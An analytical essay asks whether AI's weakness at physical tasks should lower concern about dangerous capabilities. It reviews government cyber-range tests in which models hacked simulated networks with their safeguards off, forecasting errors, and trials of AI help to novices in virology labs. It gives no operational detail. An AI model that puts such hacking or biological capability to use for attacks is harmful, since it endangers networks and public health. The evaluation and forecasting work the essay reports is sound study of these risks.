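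LeCun chose the cat because he believes it has abilities that language models lack. In an interview summarised by Slashdot, he included lasting memory and a mental model of the physical world among them. He also warned people not to mistake a vast store of knowledge for intelligence. He compared Leike's warning to a demand in 1925 for ways to control airliners that carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers could hardly have made such aircraft safe before anyone had invented the turbojet.

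If AI much smarter than people requires a design nobody has found, researchers trying to control today's designs may be working on the wrong problem. LeCun does want AI that people can control. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a 2025 talk in which he urged researchers to build systems that are safe by design, whereas developers make language models safe by fine-tuning (further training after the main training).

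But governments began regulating aviation before the jet engine existed. The United States started licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft under a 1926 law, because aircraft were already killing people. LeCun's argument is about machines that are generally smarter than people. A model with less common sense than a cat might still have a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks. The cat's abilities matter only if the dangerous capability requires them.

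### How much should one failure change a forecast?

Some invented numbers show when an everyday failure is good evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain dangerous capability is near, say within three years. She then learns that robots still can't load a dishwasher. If the capability has little to do with handling dishes, robots would probably fail at this whether it was near or not. Say the failure is 90% likely if the capability is near and 98% likely if it is far off. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

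(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

Her estimate falls from 30% to 28%, which should not change anyone's plans.

Now suppose AI fails at something the dangerous capability really requires. If the capability were near, AI would probably have mastered that task already, so the failure is only 20% likely in that case, against 90% if the capability is far off. The same formula gives

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.09

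Her estimate falls to 9%, which is a good reason to worry less. LeCun and his critics disagree mainly about whether a cat's understanding of the physical world is a prerequisite of this kind.

Failures to load a dishwasher, fold a shirt and cook an egg largely share one cause, the difficulty of handling objects, so ten such failures may be little more informative than one. If ten failures were independent, and each was evidence as weak as the dishwasher failure, together they would lower the estimate to about 15%.

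Progress on everyday tasks also gives poor warning of danger. In the first example, robots still fail at the dishwasher task in 90% of the cases in which the danger is near, so a government that waited for them to succeed before preparing would be late in those cases.

### Which dangers need sight or hands?

Most of the everyday tasks that people still cite as hard for AI require hands, while these four dangers mostly involve either no manual work or work that a person could do for the machine.

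| Danger | Does the AI need sight? | Does the AI need hands? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | No | No |
| Automated AI research | Rarely, to read charts and screens | No, though people must build and maintain the computers |
| Biological weapons | Not to give advice | Somebody needs them, but it can be a person |
| Physical attack by machines | Usually, or some other sensor | Only for some kinds |

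**Cyber attack.** The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represented a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 1, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

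GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 78%, but an attacker who can try again for about $50 does not need every attempt to succeed.

The test was easier than many real attacks would be, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with it.

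The same model could not get a single piece of laundry into a washing machine when it controlled a simulated humanoid. Someone reassured by that failure would have badly underestimated its ability to break into a network.

**Automated AI research.** AI that improves AI could speed up every other danger on the list. The work is done almost entirely on computers, so clumsy robots wouldn't hold it back. An inability to learn from experience would matter more. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of this ability that uses a complex board game, and the first results suggested that models struggle with it. This resembles the second numerical example more than the first, since a researcher who can't learn from failed experiments will make little progress. It is weaker evidence about cyber attacks, where the same issue reported signs that AI was already finding software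 vulnerabilities at scale.

**Physical attack.** Rivière and Denain found that companies were already using robots that navigate commercially, while most robots that handle objects remained in the laboratory. Robots already deliver food in several cities, carry goods through warehouses and inspect equipment in remote places. A machine that only has to reach a target needs to navigate but doesn't need to handle objects, so some physical dangers could arise before robots can fold a shirt.

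Household chores and attacks also require different levels of reliability. A family would return a robot that broke one plate in 25, but an attacker might accept a machine that failed half the time. Robots would take longer to become capable of sabotage that requires dexterity, although Anthropic has found that newer language models are better at supervising the software that moves a robot's arm.

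**Biological weapons.** This is the one danger that clearly requires hands, because somebody has to do the laboratory work. But a model can advise a person, so the dexterity of robots matters less than how well people can work with AI help. Some of the risk also comes from software work done before anyone enters a laboratory. Developers of specialised AI tools for biology sometimes withhold details to limit misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from what their developers publish.

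### What did forecasters expect?

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress during 2025, including on several measures related to dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI later compared the 421 sets of answers with the outcomes. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

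| What they forecast | When they were asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of professional hacking contest problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (a human expert's result scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
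| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level | Low | 60% chance of a rise to medium | It did |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for models acting on their own | Low | 65% chance of a rise to medium | It did |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium | 30% chance of a rise to high | It did |

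The forecasts for mathematics and machine learning were very accurate. The largest benchmark error was in hacking, where the score rose by 47 points instead of the expected 27. On the three risk levels, the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than assigning 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

The biological risk level is also a judgment by OpenAI, not a measurement. A high rating meant a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. OpenAI first applied the rating in July 2025 as a precaution, and said it lacked definitive proof that the model could help a novice that much. Epoch AI thinks a later model, GPT-5.2, probably met the standard.

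Specialists in biology made a larger error about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

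The experts had said in advance that AI reaching that level would make them five times as worried, and most expected it to happen after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, they found that it had already reached that level.

Later in 2025 the institute surveyed a different group about a similar kind of outbreak, and the median forecast was again 0.3%, not five times higher. Because the groups differed, this doesn't show that particular people ignored their own warning sign, but forecasters may find a good test score less alarming once an AI has achieved it.

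The most recent wrong forecast came from the AI Security Institute, which built the Zero Energy cybersecurity test. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the test to hold out "for a lot longer". Models had beaten an easier range in April, so its staff clearly knew that models could hack, but they seem to have underestimated how quickly they would improve.

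### Did intuitions about difficulty cause the errors?

As far as anyone can tell, focusing on a task's difficulty only partly explains the errors in the AI Digest survey's hacking forecasts. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Some wrote that they expected the benchmark to be hard and did not extend the trend in past scores, which is the kind of mistake this history would lead us to expect. Many others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing a high score because it would look like evidence of a dangerous model and bring unwelcome scrutiny.

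Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new biological threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They were wrong to doubt that models could give non-experts meaningful help. That doubt was a judgment about difficulty, but it was as much about what people can do with advice as about what machines can do.

The same respondents expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Misjudging which tasks are hard for machines cannot explain that error. But the respondents overestimated progress on software repairs, so they did not underestimate everything.

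The virology forecast looks more like a mistake about difficulty. The test asks questions that stump many specialists, and people who know how hard a question is for their colleagues may assume it is hard for a model too. But the respondents may also have been unfamiliar with the newest models, or have given a round number of years, as Alexander suspected the AI researchers in the surveys had done.

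A later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found an error in the opposite direction. The forecasters predicted how many novices would complete three laboratory tasks in a randomised trial, with and without AI.

| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
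| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst forecasts, although there were only 17 of them, so the gap could be partly due to chance. Minsky's remark that we are least aware of what our minds do best may explain their errors. A virologist who has handled cells for twenty years no longer notices the skill involved, so she overestimates how many beginners will manage it even without AI.

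Experts expected AI to take longer than it did to answer hard questions about laboratory work, and they underestimated how hard beginners would find the work itself. We would expect both errors from people who judge difficulty by their own experience. The first leads forecasts to understate the danger and the second to overstate it, so correcting for human intuition does not always make a forecast more alarming.

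### The best case for reassurance

The trial that surprised the forecasters gives the best evidence that the need for physical skill can limit a dangerous capability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of summer 2025, with their biological safeguards off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in a supplied laboratory, on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

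Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference far too small to mean anything. Yet METR (2026) notes that o3 had by then outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. Access to a model that can answer an expert's questions evidently does not give a beginner an expert's abilities.

However, the trial did find some signs that AI helped. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work.

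A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that people with AI help succeeded at a typical task about 1.4 times as often as people without it. The plausible range for this uplift was 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.6. A large uplift is unlikely on these figures, but a doubling is possible.

The trial had little power to detect such an effect because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also left out parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the work was probably easier than it would be in practice.

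Other features of the trial may have made AI look less useful than it could be. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial and wrote METR's account of it, thinks such trials may underestimate what models can do, because people take time to learn to use them well. Four new leading models came out during the trial's eight weeks.

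After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems sensible, since the results were somewhat reassuring about one group of people using one generation of models.

### Was it their hands that failed?

Some people concluded from the trial that novices lacked tacit knowledge. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined this explanation with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the laboratory notebooks.

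One of the core tasks began with a puzzle that people could solve entirely on a computer, by choosing the right components from a list. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having solved it, but many of them had asked for several components, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Only 29 made their last attempt with components that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the laboratory work may therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% using the original count.

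People who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful workers, so the others might not have done as well even with the right components. But much of the failure evidently came from bad advice on a problem that required no hands-on work. Rodriguez's group reports that models released in 2026 no longer make those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Nobody appears to have repeated the full trial with such models, so we don't know how much better novices would do now. In the second survey, the median forecaster expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

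Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating laboratory experience as a single obstacle. They estimate that people can learn basic hands-on techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual describes. They think the simplest routes to misuse require mostly the basic skills.

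The trial partly supports them. Over half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, which was more than the trial's designers had expected. But about 94% of all participants did not complete the three core tasks, so weeks of practice at single techniques don't enable most people to carry out a whole procedure.

The trial also provides no evidence about people who already have the skills. A trained biologist doesn't need a model's help with laboratory technique, and may be better than a novice at spotting its mistakes. Righetti wants trials of AI help for experts, which he expects to be much harder to run.

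Machines may eventually do some of the hands-on laboratory work, and several systems did so on harmless tasks in 2026. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that learned to operate a robot arm by writing and reusing its own programs, without anyone demonstrating the movements. It checked each step with the laboratory's ordinary instruments and went on to complete a four-hour procedure. In *WetRobo* (2026), a coding agent got a robot to perform a task involving caps in two laboratories. A conventional robot model trained on demonstrations from one laboratory worked there but failed in the other.

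Laboratories run by AI agents still depend on people for much of the work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan and run experiments on DNA from a written request. A user needs less practical skill than before, but people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns. The experiments did not involve living cells, and they do not show that a novice could do anything dangerous there.

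Companies now test how much laboratory work AI models can do alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one such evaluation, in which GPT-6.2 Astra attempts a procedure with harmless organisms in a simulation. A simulation can show whether a model plans the steps correctly, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen after a physical accident, such as a real robot dropping a tube.

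### Does slow deployment leave time to react?

Narayanan gives a different reason for calm in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argues that new technology takes so long to spread that society doesn't need to predict breakthroughs or know what will be hard for machines. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo's years of testing gave policymakers plenty of time to plan for drivers who might lose their jobs, though he complains that they wasted it.

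He is right about driverless taxis, and probably about household robots. Each new city or home brings new problems, and a company needs customers, insurance and permission. Biological weapons also involve physical steps that take time and give the authorities chances to intervene.

A software attack has few of these delays. An attacker doesn't need a factory, a licence or satisfied customers, and can copy a working program at almost no cost. The ability to attack can also arrive quickly. The institute's report on Zero Energy came eight months after its report of the first success against a small, weakly defended network. Defenders do face slow deployment, because a hospital or water company may need months to replace old software. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".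 Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports NCSC's advice that organisations reassess their resilience now.

Narayanan's argument has some force even here, because companies can delay a model's release or restrict how the public uses it, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Epoch AI noticed a spike in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos appeared, and people usually disclose flaws to get them fixed.

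But this delay depends on a few companies keeping control of the best models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it, including its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models could match GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber skills by the middle of 2027.

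Governments are also testing models from outside the leading American companies. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American testers jointly assessed a Chinese model in July, including its ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

A few months leaves little time to build defences. Righetti estimates that recent filters for chemical and biological requests took teams of engineers months to develop, and he advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed. The experts in the 2025 biological study put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. They put it at 0.4% if companies also kept their models closed and hard to misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Legislatures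 rarely pass such a law and bring it into force within four to seven months.
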